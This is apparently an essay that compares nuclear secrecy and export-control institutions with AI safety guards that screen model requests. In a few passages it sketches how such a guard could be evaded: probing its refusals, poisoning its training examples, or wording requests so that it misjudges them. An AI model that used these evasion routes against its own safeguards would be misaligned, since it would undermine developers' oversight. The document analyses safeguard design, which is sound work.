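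The arrangement has lasted. *Nuclear and Radiological Threats*, by Allen and Buckley of Livermore, describes a Nuclear Assessment Program that began under the Department of Energy in 1977 and is almost certainly the same effort. The Department of Homeland Security took over its management in 2003. Its staff still assess nuclear threats as they arrive, for customers that include the FBI, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. They also assess some chemical and biological threats, track the smuggling of nuclear material, and help other agencies work out what set off a radiation alarm.

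### The search team and its false alarms

Most members of NEST work at the weapons laboratories on design, diagnostics or radiation safety, and volunteer to be on call. NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* describes them as technical specialists who use their knowledge of nuclear weapons to work out what a device is and defeat it. The arrangement is fairly cheap, at about $260 million a year according to Tilden and Boyd, and a Senate committee concluded in 1996 that no other organisation could duplicate it. The United States therefore relies on the people who design and maintain its own nuclear weapons to detect other nuclear bombs. A country that stopped employing weapons designers would eventually have to find another way to train people to recognise a weapon.

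In its early years the team's existence was secret. Officials acknowledged it in 1977, after concluding that the team would have to work with local police and politicians in an emergency. Cooperation with local people was slow to improve. In 1994 more than 800 people from NEST, the FBI, the military and other agencies took part in Mirage Gold, an exercise in New Orleans to find and disable mock nuclear devices, but the planners included no state or local police. The participants found the devices but failed to recognise drawings of one bomb's firing system, which had turned up in a raid and might have helped them disable it. Someone at the agencies surely knew enough to read the drawings.

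Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior department official in charge of NEST, thought the exercise was rigged. He complained that the organisers had put equipment in place beforehand and leaked the device's location and other information. He then asked for a full review, which a former Livermore official chaired. A small closed group has trouble finding judges who know the subject and have no ties to the group. It also needs honest exercises, because there are no real bombs to find and exercises are the only way to estimate its detection rate.

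Searches of real places start with a simple test and follow up with a more demanding one. In October 2001 the CIA told the president that, according to one source, terrorists might have a nuclear weapon bound for New York. NEST and the FBI drove vans with simple radiation detectors around the city. If a reading was high enough, they sent a second van with a more precise instrument, and the laboratories judged its data. The search covered more than 900 places over almost four years and found nothing alarming. The training-data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built also follows a simple test with a more demanding one.

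A weak early inspection can create a lot of work later. In 2005 a radiation detector went off at a port in Sri Lanka. The reading fitted either a hidden plutonium weapon or a common industrial source, but before anyone could tell which, the container had left on one of up to six ships. The most likely ship was carrying scrap metal to Mumbai. Indian authorities inspected it and said it was clean, so American teams boarded other ships off Europe and the US East Coast, including two bound for New York. Eventually the Americans persuaded India to look again, and inspectors with better equipment found a discarded industrial source in the scrap.

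### The Nth Country Experiment

Protecting crude designs makes most sense if outsiders cannot easily work them out for themselves. Livermore tested this in the 1960s with the *Nth Country Experiment*, when officials were worried about which country would be next to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has assembled what is known about the test.

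In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to use only public sources to design a "credible" nuclear weapon with a yield large enough to give a small country more weight in its foreign relations. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The three had to avoid secret documents, but they still needed clearances, because under US law any weapon design they produced would be secret as soon as they wrote it down. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, explained that a raised eyebrow or look of surprise might otherwise have given them an answer.

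The laboratory had planned for one year, but the physicists, working part-time, took about three. In April 1967 they were ready for a "hypothetical test". They then toured government agencies giving secret briefings in the style of a television news programme. They learned whether their design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

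When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had Livermore's computers and library, and their report has a section on possible security leaks they came across at the laboratory and in published work. They never built anything, and Frank thought the practical skill of making a weapon was much harder to pass on than facts on paper. But they chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about speed, so three years may be an overestimate.

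By the experimenters' account, they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published work in neighbouring fields. Both advantages are permanent, so secrecy about designs can delay a capable group but cannot stop it for good. The National Security Archive regards access to nuclear material as the biggest obstacle. The project estimated that a plant to make the material would cost $60 million in 1960s money and need several hundred staff. Lack of design knowledge therefore works best as one barrier among several, and would matter more if the material were easier to get. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden said that a terrorist group could build a bomb, but only with a lot of technical skill and resources.

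A filtered generator is much like Dobson and Selden, since it was trained on much of the surrounding science. The small models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could not have done the physics that took the two men three years. A much stronger generator might work out some of what its developer left out of the training data, and the developer would then depend more heavily on the guard. Filtering probably offers less protection as models get better at research, unless the hazard also requires something a model cannot supply, as a bomb requires uranium or plutonium.

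One kind of knowledge still worth keeping secret after an experiment like this is an expert's verdict on a design. Dobson and Selden believed their design was sound but could not be sure until Frank told them, and a hostile group would have no such expert to ask. The people who assess threat letters can give that kind of verdict, so they have to be careful about what their reactions reveal. An extortionist who sends in a drawing and then sees search teams fill a city learns that experts took it seriously. NEST's searchers dress like ordinary pedestrians, which helps to avoid giving that signal as well as to prevent panic.

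The other is a good reading list. When the Department of Energy released the experiment's reports, its reviewers blacked out the whole bibliography and every discussion of the open sources, although anyone could have found those works in a library. A list of the useful works would save someone designing a weapon months of searching. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset for a similar reason. Dobson and Selden have since told journalists about some of the sources they used, including a 1960 report by a private planning association on the spread of nuclear weapons.

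## Declassification reviewers and network guards: screening text for secrets

The reviewers who blacked out the Nth Country bibliography decided, page by page, what could leave a secret archive. Weapons laboratories and military networks screen reports, emails and slides for the same purpose every day. This is the older arrangement most like an AI guard, because the screener must judge almost entirely from the text.

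### From author to release

At Los Alamos, anyone who writes about a potentially secret subject must take the document to a derivative classifier. According to Sinkula, the classifier first checks whether the laboratory has authorised them to judge that subject. If not, they pass the document to a colleague or to the Classification Office. A document on improvised bombs, for instance, needs a classifier with Sigma 20 access. The classifier then compares the text with the classification guides and sets its classification level. If the author wants to publish, the Classification Office normally reviews the document again.

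UCOR's *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a notice from a contractor at Oak Ridge, requires review even of documents that contain nothing secret, as long as a guide covers their subject. The rule makes sense because authors are poor judges of which harmless facts become secret in combination. Los Alamos exempts administrative emails and emailed technical material that has already been reviewed, but Sinkula warns that a recipient can create a secret by adding a comment to the original message in a reply.

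Besides expertise, a classifier needs a manager's nomination and a clearance for weapons data, and must pass a test and retake one every two years. Only classifiers may hold the guides. Other employees can read extracts that give broad guidance and the reasons for secrecy, but not the detailed entries. The colonel at Oak Ridge had first wanted to give staff instructions without reasons. The Department of Energy (2022) reported that it maintained 128 guides, all software-readable. That format makes screening tools easier to build, but it would also make a stolen set easier to search.

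A classifier who has the right guide still has to interpret it, because its entries use general terms that rarely appear in working documents. A fact that no guide mentions may also be secret. Mason, who was an engineer at Y-12, writes in *Ferrets and Topic Maps* that classifiers there must understand how the plant makes its products, how designers put them together and what the materials can do. They must also remember earlier decisions and know what the public has already learned.

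### Guards between networks

Armed forces keep secrets on separate networks, but people on those networks still have to exchange messages with people outside. In computer security, the device between a secret network and a less secret one is also called a guard. It is called a *network guard* here to distinguish it from an AI guard.

*Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (1994), a conference paper from the company Secure Computing, describes a guard that let users of a Secret network exchange email with unclassified users. The computers on the Secret side did not label individual messages, because affordable commercial equipment never produced labels that were reliable enough. Any outgoing message could therefore contain secrets. The guard checked that the sender and recipient were on an approved list, that the sender had attached a suitable label and a digital signature, and that any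 attachment was of a permitted type.

Those checks establish who vouched for a message, but the sender may have been wrong to vouch for it. Network guards therefore also search the text for forbidden terms, using a "dirty word list". If one turns up, the device can hold the message for a person to read and release. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists "Reliable Human Review" among the functions its X-ARBITOR device supports. X-ARBITOR handles strictly formatted messages, Office documents and PDF files. Formatted messages are easier to screen than ordinary prose because an administrator can restrict what each field contains, for example by allowing only a latitude in a latitude field.

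Word lists miss nicknames and paraphrases, and they block innocent messages that contain a listed term, but they can still prevent many careless mistakes. Federal News Network's *Army software filters classified info* (2011), relaying another outlet, reported that a keyword filter had cut leaks of classified data by 85% at an Army centre in Kansas. That figure can include only leaks that somebody noticed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations not to rely on such devices alone, but also to study how their staff behave and manage information.

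### Oak Ridge's document scanner

Around 2000, engineers at Y-12 built Ferret, a scanner that could look for combinations of facts, to help classifiers with their reading. Mason explains it with an imaginary secrecy guide for cars, taken from a training exercise. Under this guide, the existence of electronic fuel injection is public, the technology behind it is Confidential, and the fact that a particular model uses it is Secret. In the example, a car owner writes that he gets 225 horsepower from his Audi A4 by reprogramming the turbo boost and injector timing.

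Ferret would infer fuel injection from "injector" and an engine computer from "reprogramming." Together these imply electronic fuel injection, which makes the sentence Confidential. "Audi A4" is on a list of specific vehicles, which raises the sentence to Secret. The owner never mentioned electronic fuel injection, so a search for the phrase would have found nothing.

The version Mason describes held about 1,600 concepts under 5,400 names, with 2,100 implications linking them and 800 classification rules. Most rules applied only when two, three or four concepts appeared close together, for example in one paragraph. Ferret highlighted suspect passages in blue for Confidential or red for Secret. The classifier could click on a passage to see which rule had caught it, and then made the decision. Route Fifty's *Weapons agency finds answers with topic maps* (2005) reports that Ferret also checked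 draft emails and that the department was selling the technology under the name "Q". Mason gives the scanner's speed, over 2,000 words a second, but no detection rate or false-positive rate.

### Why the list is secret too

A spy who stole a list of forbidden words would learn which materials, places and project names matter, and could start looking there. The network guard's list is also exposed, because the guard has to use it on a machine connected to the less secret network.

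The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2005) helps reviewers at other agencies notice documents that might contain nuclear secrets. It warns that it "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified". A reviewer who finds one of its terms in a suspicious context refers the document to someone qualified. The terms are indicators broad enough to publish, so the qualified reviewers must read many harmless documents.

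Losing Ferret's files would be far more damaging. They linked part numbers, nicknames and codewords to what they stood for, and building names to the materials workers processed there. The scanner could not have recognised a revealing sentence without those links. Mason (2007), in *Why Not a Topic Map?*, adds that Ferret produced an index of its findings in each document, which would show a thief which passages to read.

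An outsider who can submit text and see what comes back may be able to work out what is on the list without stealing it. Feynman did this with the wartime censors at Los Alamos, who read the staff's mail and returned letters that broke their rules, citing the paragraph. They returned one letter because they suspected that a curious string of digits was a code. They also removed his wife's shopping list, which asked for litharge and glycerine to make cement, along with hot dogs and laundry. He eventually learned what would pass well enough to win money betting on it. He once got a letter through that gave the size and position of a hole in the site's fence. He had written it as a complaint about the administration, which the rules allowed.

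An AI developer has an advantage over the censors because it can look for accounts that send many near-identical requests and block them. It can also withhold the reason for a refusal. That makes it harder to work out which requests will be refused, but honest users don't learn the reason either.

### Nine cabinets

A reviewer has to compare each document with what the institution already knows, so reviewers tend to accumulate secrets. After the war, Feynman went back to Los Alamos to finish some papers and needed a document from the library, which kept its documents in a vault with armed guards in front.

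Freddy DeHoffman, who decided which documents the laboratory could declassify, was tired of running to the library, so he kept a copy of every document in it in nine filing cabinets at his office. Feynman found the office open and the light on. While he waited, he tried some likely combinations, then picked the lock on the secretary's desk to look for a written one. He found only the value of pi, which did not work. As he was leaving, it occurred to him that DeHoffman would use a mathematical constant, so he went back and tried *e*. The cabinet opened, and the other eight had the same combination. By Feynman's account, they held all the theory and calculations for the bomb, as well as how much uranium it needed.

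Feynman is again the only witness, but the motive he attributes to DeHoffman is plausible. The laboratory had focused on protecting the originals, while an overworked reviewer had made a second collection for his own convenience. Feynman was cleared and had worked on the bomb, so little harm came of it.

Los Alamos has since accumulated millions more weapons documents, and *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes a new AI tool that makes classified ones searchable. The tool should spare staff the trips that annoyed DeHoffman, but unless it checks need-to-know for each result, one borrowed login could expose more than his cabinets did. AI developers should expect engineers who build a guard to make similar copies of its dangerous examples, because they will want them wherever they are working.

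### How often the screeners are wrong

The published error rates measure different things, and few measure detection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) reports that Department of Energy reviewers at the National Archives re-examined more than 2.5 million declassified pages in 2006 and found nine that they thought should have stayed secret. That is fewer than four pages in a million, but it is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many pages containing nuclear secrets the first reviewers had to find. If there were 900, they caught 99% of them, but if there were only ten, they caught one.

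The DOE Office of Inspector General (2014), the department's internal watchdog, got a much worse figure from a smaller sample of 231 documents and emails, 65% of which had marking errors. These included classification levels that were too high or too low and missing details about who had classified the document and for how long. Most of the errors may have put no secret at risk, but they would still matter to a network guard that relies on labels.

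Reviewers increasingly have software to advise them, and the advice can mislead them. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In the first, 14 participants judged whether 24 short excerpts about one weapon system were classified, as 16 of them were. The screen showed a correct suggestion for half of the excerpts, a wrong one for a quarter and none for the rest. Correct suggestions improved judgement and wrong ones made it worse. When a machine-learning program wrongly labelled a classified excerpt unclassified and displayed the terms behind its score, accuracy fell 25% below the unaided level. Wrong suggestions without an explanation caused no significant drop.

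In the second experiment, seven people read full documents, some over a hundred pages long, with help from a program based on the classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42%. But participants who accepted a wrong "unclassified" verdict were more confident than those who rightly overruled one. The group was too small for statistical tests, and the researchers do not claim the task matches real reviewing.

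People are also bad at spotting rare things, so a reviewer may miss a larger share of a program's mistakes as the program improves. An AI developer that sends doubtful cases to human reviewers has the same problem. The reviewers give an independent opinion only if they judge the text before seeing the guard's verdict, which takes longer.

Stites and colleagues withheld the accuracy figures for security reasons and published only the changes. Readers can still infer something from a doubled score, which must have started at 50% or below. At least some participants working alone must therefore have misjudged half or more of the classified documents. The marking was strict, since choosing Secret for a Confidential document counted as wrong. Guard developers face a similar choice about what to publish, because a detection rate helps customers judge the product but also helps attackers estimate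 how many attempts they might need.

### Withholding too much

The Los Alamos rules penalize errors in both directions, although people often say that reviewers keep too much secret because only a release can get them into trouble. Sinkula counts marking a Confidential document as Secret as a misclassification, and a grossly careless classifier can lose the job for marking documents too high or too low. Honest mistakes rarely bring any penalty. But a secret that gets out may appear in a newspaper, while a harmless document marked Secret sits in a safe, and the people who would object never learn that it exists. Employees may challenge a marking without fear of retribution, but only if they have seen the document.

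The procedures also favour secrecy. When two entries in the guides conflict, the classifier follows the stricter one until someone clarifies them. A classifier may raise a document's level but may not lower it or declassify the document. At one NNSA site, the inspectors found a tool in the classified email system that marked every message as Secret nuclear weapons data, which gave it a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%. The inspectors said that wrong markings get in the way of sharing information, and Sinkula makes the same point about agencies whose staff hold different clearances.

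AI developers feel some of this pressure, since a dangerous answer can make the news, while wrongly refusing a chemistry student's question usually won't. Unlike classification offices, they also have a reason to avoid refusing too much, because their customers can leave.

Careful review also creates backlogs. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most records after 25 years. The National Security Agency had expected to have 50 years and suddenly faced tens of millions of pages, according to Route Fifty's *App helps NSA speed-clean U.S. secret documents* (1999). It hired a contractor and turned to software. Congress then required agencies to check such records page by page for nuclear secrets, unless a set of files was highly unlikely to contain any. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) had already noted that making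 fewer subjects secret would not by itself open the archives, because someone still had to read the documents.

At a minute a page, the 2.5 million pages in the 2006 re-examination would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, or more than two years for each of the nine pages found. Stites and colleagues say that the volume waiting for review is still growing, and export-licensing offices also have backlogs. Human release would be harder still for a popular AI service. A guard that read ten million harmless messages a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would send 10,000 of them to reviewers each day.

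### Which of Anderson's requirements a neural guard can meet

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set the standard that engineers still use for a trustworthy checkpoint. It describes a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to access data. The mechanism must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A guard made from a neural network meets some of these requirements better than others.

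Making sure the system always invokes the guard is mostly a matter of routing. A developer that runs the generator on its own servers can send every request and answer through the guard. It also has to cover routes that are easy to overlook, such as internal test versions, much as Los Alamos has to watch for replies to emails it has already reviewed. If the developer lets people download the generator, they can run it without the guard.

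Resistance to tampering is harder to achieve. Ordinary security can protect a neural guard's files from alteration, but the guard also learns its behaviour from training examples, so someone who slipped in false ones would have tampered with it before it was installed. An attacker can also leave the guard intact and word a request so that the guard misjudges it. Clever wording is much less effective against a device that only compares a label with an approved list.

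No neural guard is small enough to verify. Even a small language model has millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers cannot read as they could read Ferret's 800 rules. There is also no exact definition of a hazardous request to check the guard against. Network guards have a milder form of this problem, because engineers can prove that one never passes a message without the required label but cannot prove that the label is accurate.

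A short program can hold each answer until a neural guard returns a verdict, and block the answer if none arrives. Engineers could check that program line by line to be sure that the guard reads every answer before release, but they would have to test the guard to estimate how often it judges correctly.

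## Export licensing: a few reviewers and many uninformed exporters

Classifiers at Los Alamos read most technical documents before they leave the laboratory, but export officials cannot review all of a country's trade. They see only the sales that exporters bring to them, so salespeople and shipping clerks who know nothing about weapons have to decide which ones to submit. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does most of the reviewing. It licenses exports of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

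### One application

Suppose an American company wants to sell an industrial furnace to a metalworks abroad. Its export clerk first looks for the furnace on the Commerce Control List, which describes many controlled goods by measurable features such as size or temperature. The clerk can compare the list with the furnace's brochure without knowing why the government chose those limits. If the company is unsure, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, which should answer within 14 days under *Part 750*, its rules for handling applications.

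A furnace that isn't on the list of controlled goods may still need a licence because of its buyer or its intended use. The government publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people it believes are acting against US security or foreign policy, and exporters usually need a licence to sell to them. Exporters also need one if they know the goods will go into a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme. The clerk therefore has to ask what the furnace is for, and the buyer may lie in reply.

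*Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) gives officials 90 days after the bureau registers an application to decide it or send it to the president, and sets the steps within that limit. If the departments disagree at every level, the steps take exactly 90 days.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
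| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official, decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, made up of department heads, decides by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| A department that objects may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

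The Department of Defense looks mainly at goods with military value, the Department of Energy at goods useful for nuclear weapons, and the State Department at several categories, including missile technology. Energy would be the natural reviewer for the furnace. The 1995 order also gave the CIA's Nonproliferation Center a nonvoting seat on both committees, so it could supply intelligence without taking part in the decision.

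A department that wants to refuse a license must give its reasons and cite the law within 30 days, or the bureau assumes it has no objection. Time spent checking the buyer abroad or waiting for the applicant to answer questions does not count toward the deadline, so a lawful decision can take longer than 90 days.

When the bureau intends to refuse, it must tell the company within five days, but it gives specific reasons only as far as security and foreign policy allow. It can also return the application without action. A Defense official told Millhollin (1992), who ran a research group on the spread of nuclear weapons, that for a country like Iran this was usually a polite refusal, used because the government had information against the sale and did not want to reveal it with a public rejection. The signal may have been too subtle, because Commerce approved several of these sales after another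 department had recommended returning the applications.

Outright refusals are rare. In fiscal 2023 the bureau denied 2% of 37,943 applications (Reuters, *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, Maritime Professional, 2025) and approved 85% (Bloomberg, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics). It presumably returned most of the remaining 13%.

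### What the reviewers can see

The reviewers are all cleared officials, but they do not all see the same information. The bureau writes reports on how far it trusts particular foreign buyers and keeps these reports on a Secret-level website. According to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, few people at Defense and Energy could open that site. Energy's reviewers sometimes did not know that a report existed, so they did not know to ask for it.

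Some reviewers got around this by recommending that an application be denied, because a dispute would force the bureau to share what it knew. That gets them the information, but it takes up a committee's time and turns a question into a formal objection. An AI developer could create the same problem by letting its human reviewers see a flagged message but not the account's history.

Defense also believed the bureau had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting anyone. The bureau acknowledged doing so for five, saying that the conditions were redundant or did not apply. Defense officials found out only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new ones.

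Officials rarely visit a buyer before deciding on an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Exporters filed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, so there was roughly one advance check for every 560. A later visit can show that a buyer lied, which helps with the next application, but the goods have already shipped.

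### Red flags and letters that leave out the reason

The bureau publishes a list of *red flags*, signs that a buyer may be hiding something. Examples include refusing to say what the product is for, having a business with no use for it, and turning down the usual installation and training. A salesperson can notice these signs without knowing anything about weapons. The bureau also uses several kinds of private notice to warn companies without giving them all the evidence.

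| Notice | What the exporter learns | What the exporter should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier list" letter | Names of foreign parties that may be diverting goods, for example to Russia | Check dealings with them for red flags |
| Project Guardian request | An item or buyer linked to attempts to obtain US goods illegally | Hold or refuse the order and call the bureau's local office |
| "Red flag" letter | A customer has previously done something unauthorised | Resolve the concern before shipping |
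| "Is informed" letter | Certain items, buyers or activities now need a licence | Apply for one before going ahead |

The "is informed" letter is the only one of these that imposes a licence requirement. Each "is informed" letter sets out what needs a licence, how the bureau will review applications and how to apply, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), a law firm's summary. Anyone who goes ahead without a licence risks civil or criminal penalties. Ignoring a "red flag" letter is not an offence in itself, but it counts against the company if the bureau later brings a case, according to Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024).

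An exporter can obey an "is informed" letter without a security clearance. The intelligence behind the letter may have come from an intercepted call or an informant, but the exporter's clerk needs to know only that this product may not go to that buyer without permission. The colonel at Oak Ridge also wanted to give his staff rules without reasons, but that approach suits exporters better. The furnace poses no explosion hazard in the exporter's warehouse, and the company does not have to adapt the rule to new circumstances, because the bureau reviews each sale.

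The letter still shows a private company which of its customers the government is watching, and an employee could warn the customer. It also binds only the company that receives it, so the buyer can try a rival supplier. The bureau sent letters to some chip companies before it announced new restrictions on advanced chips in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS List Shows Companies Suspected of Shipping Controlled Items to Russia* (2024). Public rules of that kind bind every exporter but also reveal to foreign buyers which products to avoid ordering.

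An AI developer could send similar notices to companies that build products on its generator. It could tell a company that one customer's requests need review without revealing the pattern that prompted the notice.

Exporters who rely on indicators need someone to ask when a case is unclear, and it is uncertain how easily they can now get an answer. Reuters reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who became head of the bureau in March 2025, urged staff to limit their contact with companies. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a slowdown in government training for exporters. Meanwhile, penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The bureau says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before,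 though some of the additional inquiries may have been about the status of licence applications.

### Teaching customs officers what to look for

Customs officers are the last people who can stop a shipment that should have had a licence. NNSA (2004) announced a new course, Commodity Identification Training, and offered it to border officials around the world. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2011), the course familiarises officers with the materials, components and equipment that weapons programmes try to buy, and makes the control lists less complicated. The officers can also call on technical experts.

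An officer can learn that a pump of a certain shape and material deserves a second look without learning what it does in a weapons plant. One aid is a booklet from Argonne, another Department of Energy laboratory, that lists sensitive chemicals in six ways so that an inspector can check whether one falls under export controls. A report on sen.news describes the interception of an industrial chemical that inspectors do not traditionally look for, but one success is not enough to calculate a detection rate.

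Border staff from more than 60 countries have trained at HAMMER, a training centre at the Hanford nuclear site, according to its *Training Services*. That figure covers training on weapons smuggling in general as well as this course. Idaho National Laboratory (2023) offers a simulated border incident in which officers identify goods and decide whether to stop them, which gives them practice with cases they may never meet at work.

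The experts decide what goes into the course and the booklet, and they take calls from officers who are unsure. Hundreds of officers can therefore use a few specialists' knowledge without acquiring it, much as software that screens DNA orders compares them with a list. This works best when the item is unusual. An ordinary lathe on its way to a shell factory looks like any other lathe, so the officer would have to know about the factory to recognize the problem.

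### Consarc: the exporter warned the experts

In 1989 Iraq ordered high-temperature furnaces from Consarc, a company in Rancocas, New Jersey, saying it needed them to make artificial limbs for people wounded in its war with Iran. Consarc told the Commerce Department about the sale and warned that the furnaces could also help a nuclear weapons programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Asks Court for Ruling Against Iraq*. Consarc could not tell whether Iraq was lying, but it recognised what the furnaces could do and reported it, which is what a licensing system needs from an exporter.

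The Commerce Department told Consarc that it did not need a licence. The company's president, Raymond Roberts, said in JTA's *White House, Fearing Intentions, Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq* that the department had found no "strategic significance" in the furnaces. No application went to the other departments, so the nuclear experts at the Energy Department had nothing to review.

In June 1990, just before the furnaces were due to leave, the State Department contacted the Customs Service, which held them for 20 days. The Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony from the group Millhollin ran, attributes this to luck. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Ex-Officials Assail U.S. Policy on Past Technology Sales to Iraq* reports that Richard Perle, a former Defense official, later said his old department learned of the sale in July, when the crates were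 already on a dock in Baltimore. Reports also disagree on whether there were three furnaces or five.

The White House blocked the sale in July, two weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait. It had to step in because on 1 July the United States and its allies had dropped export controls on 30 categories of equipment, including this type of furnace. MEES's *US Blocks Export of Industrial Furnaces to Iraq* (1990), citing the New York Times, reports that the Pentagon and several Republican senators had pressed for the decision, pointing to evidence that the furnaces were going to a military complex south of Baghdad. Officials told Roberts they were concerned about the buyer's intentions, not the equipment.

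Commerce officials seem to have asked only whether the product was on the list, which is quick to answer but is the wrong question when the danger lies in the buyer. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found that Commerce had also failed to send other nuclear cases to Energy and missile cases to State, against its own procedures. The 1995 order addressed such problems by letting those departments review any application, but it would not necessarily have helped Consarc. Under today's rules, the bureau can still return an application in the first nine days if it decides that no licence is needed. If that decision is mistaken, the other departments don't see the application.

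### Matrix Churchill: what the British licensing officials were not told

Matrix Churchill, a company in Coventry, made machine tools, which can cut metal precisely for car parts or artillery shells. More than £10 million of its turnover in 1989 came from Iraq. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how Iraq used the firm to equip its weapons factories. The licence applications described civilian uses, but the first exports, which the British government approved in 1987, went to a plant at Taji that made shells for artillery rockets. Later exports went to Iraq's missile and nuclear programmes.

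The reviewers could not have learned this from the machines. They needed information about the factories, which the British intelligence agencies had. Paul Henderson, the firm's managing director, regularly gave the agencies information about Iraq. Nobody outside the agencies knew that they had sources inside the company.

In February 1996 the judge Sir Richard Scott published the findings of a public inquiry into the affair. *Report of the Inquiry into the Export of Defence Equipment* (Scott, 1996) examined what ministers and officials had known. Scott concluded that William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, would not have agreed to let the firm's applications through if he had known what the intelligence showed about why Iraq wanted the machines. He did not blame ministers for not knowing.

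The same secrecy then misled Customs, which enforced the rules. In March and May 1990 it learned from West German authorities, rather than from Britain's own intelligence agencies, that Iraq was using the firm's machines for military purposes. It investigated, and in 1991 it charged three executives, including Henderson, with deceiving the government about the machines' use. Their defence was that the government had known exactly what the firm was doing. Another part of the government had been relying on Henderson's reports.

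Ministers signed certificates to keep official papers out of court, but the judge overturned them, according to a BBC account reproduced in SourceWatch's *Lord Justice Scott*. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, admitted in the witness box that he had not mentioned munitions when he spoke of Iraq using the machines for general engineering. In 1996 Peter Hain, an opposition MP, told the House of Commons that Scott had found papers at the Ministry of Defence that would have stopped the trial, and that the ministry had shown them to neither the prosecution nor the defence (Hansard, 1996).

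Missing intelligence was only part of the problem. Britain had guidelines limiting defence sales to Iran and Iraq, but between August 1988 and July 1990 junior ministers agreed among themselves to interpret them more liberally. This let through machine tools that officials would previously have refused. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* reports that the ministers did not tell Parliament. Even a reviewer who knew everything about the Taji plant would have been working for ministers who wanted the trade, so better sharing of intelligence might have changed only some decisions.

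The intelligence agencies could have told the licensing office to refuse particular applications without saying why, the official equivalent of an "is informed" letter. But a refusal might have ended the visits and contacts that made Henderson useful, and Iraq might have asked how the British knew. An AI developer faces a smaller version of this choice when it watches a suspicious account to learn what the account's owner wants, because the owner will notice unless the guard keeps letting some requests through.

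### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

The American bureau was stretched well before its recent delays. GAO counted 217 licensing and rule-writing posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications the bureau processed rose by 53%, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per post to about 174. Meanwhile, the bureau added 76 posts in enforcement and 104 in a new office for foreign communications technology.

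Early in February 2025 the bureau paused applications while the new administration reviewed its policies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). Bloomberg found the pause still in effect in March. By 1 August Reuters was reporting that thousands of applications were stuck, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. By April 2026, Bloomberg found, nearly a fifth of the 218 people on the licensing side had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and ten of the 12 most senior licensing posts had changed hands.

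The official average suggests a milder problem. The bureau took 38 days per application on average in fiscal 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter comparing 62 days with 38, but most of that rise had happened by the end of 2024, before the hold and the departures. The bureau processed fewer applications in 2025, about 30,500. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that this was partly because of a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

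An average of this kind can hide a backlog because it counts only finished applications. If the bureau decided easy cases and set hard ones aside, the average could stay level while the number of undecided applications grew.

Surveys of exporters include pending applications. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* is based on replies from 31 technology companies in early 2026. Of these, 56% reported an average review time above 180 days and 22% reported one within the legal limit. It cautions that companies with bad experiences were more likely to reply and that two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the others, though the second group had only seven companies.

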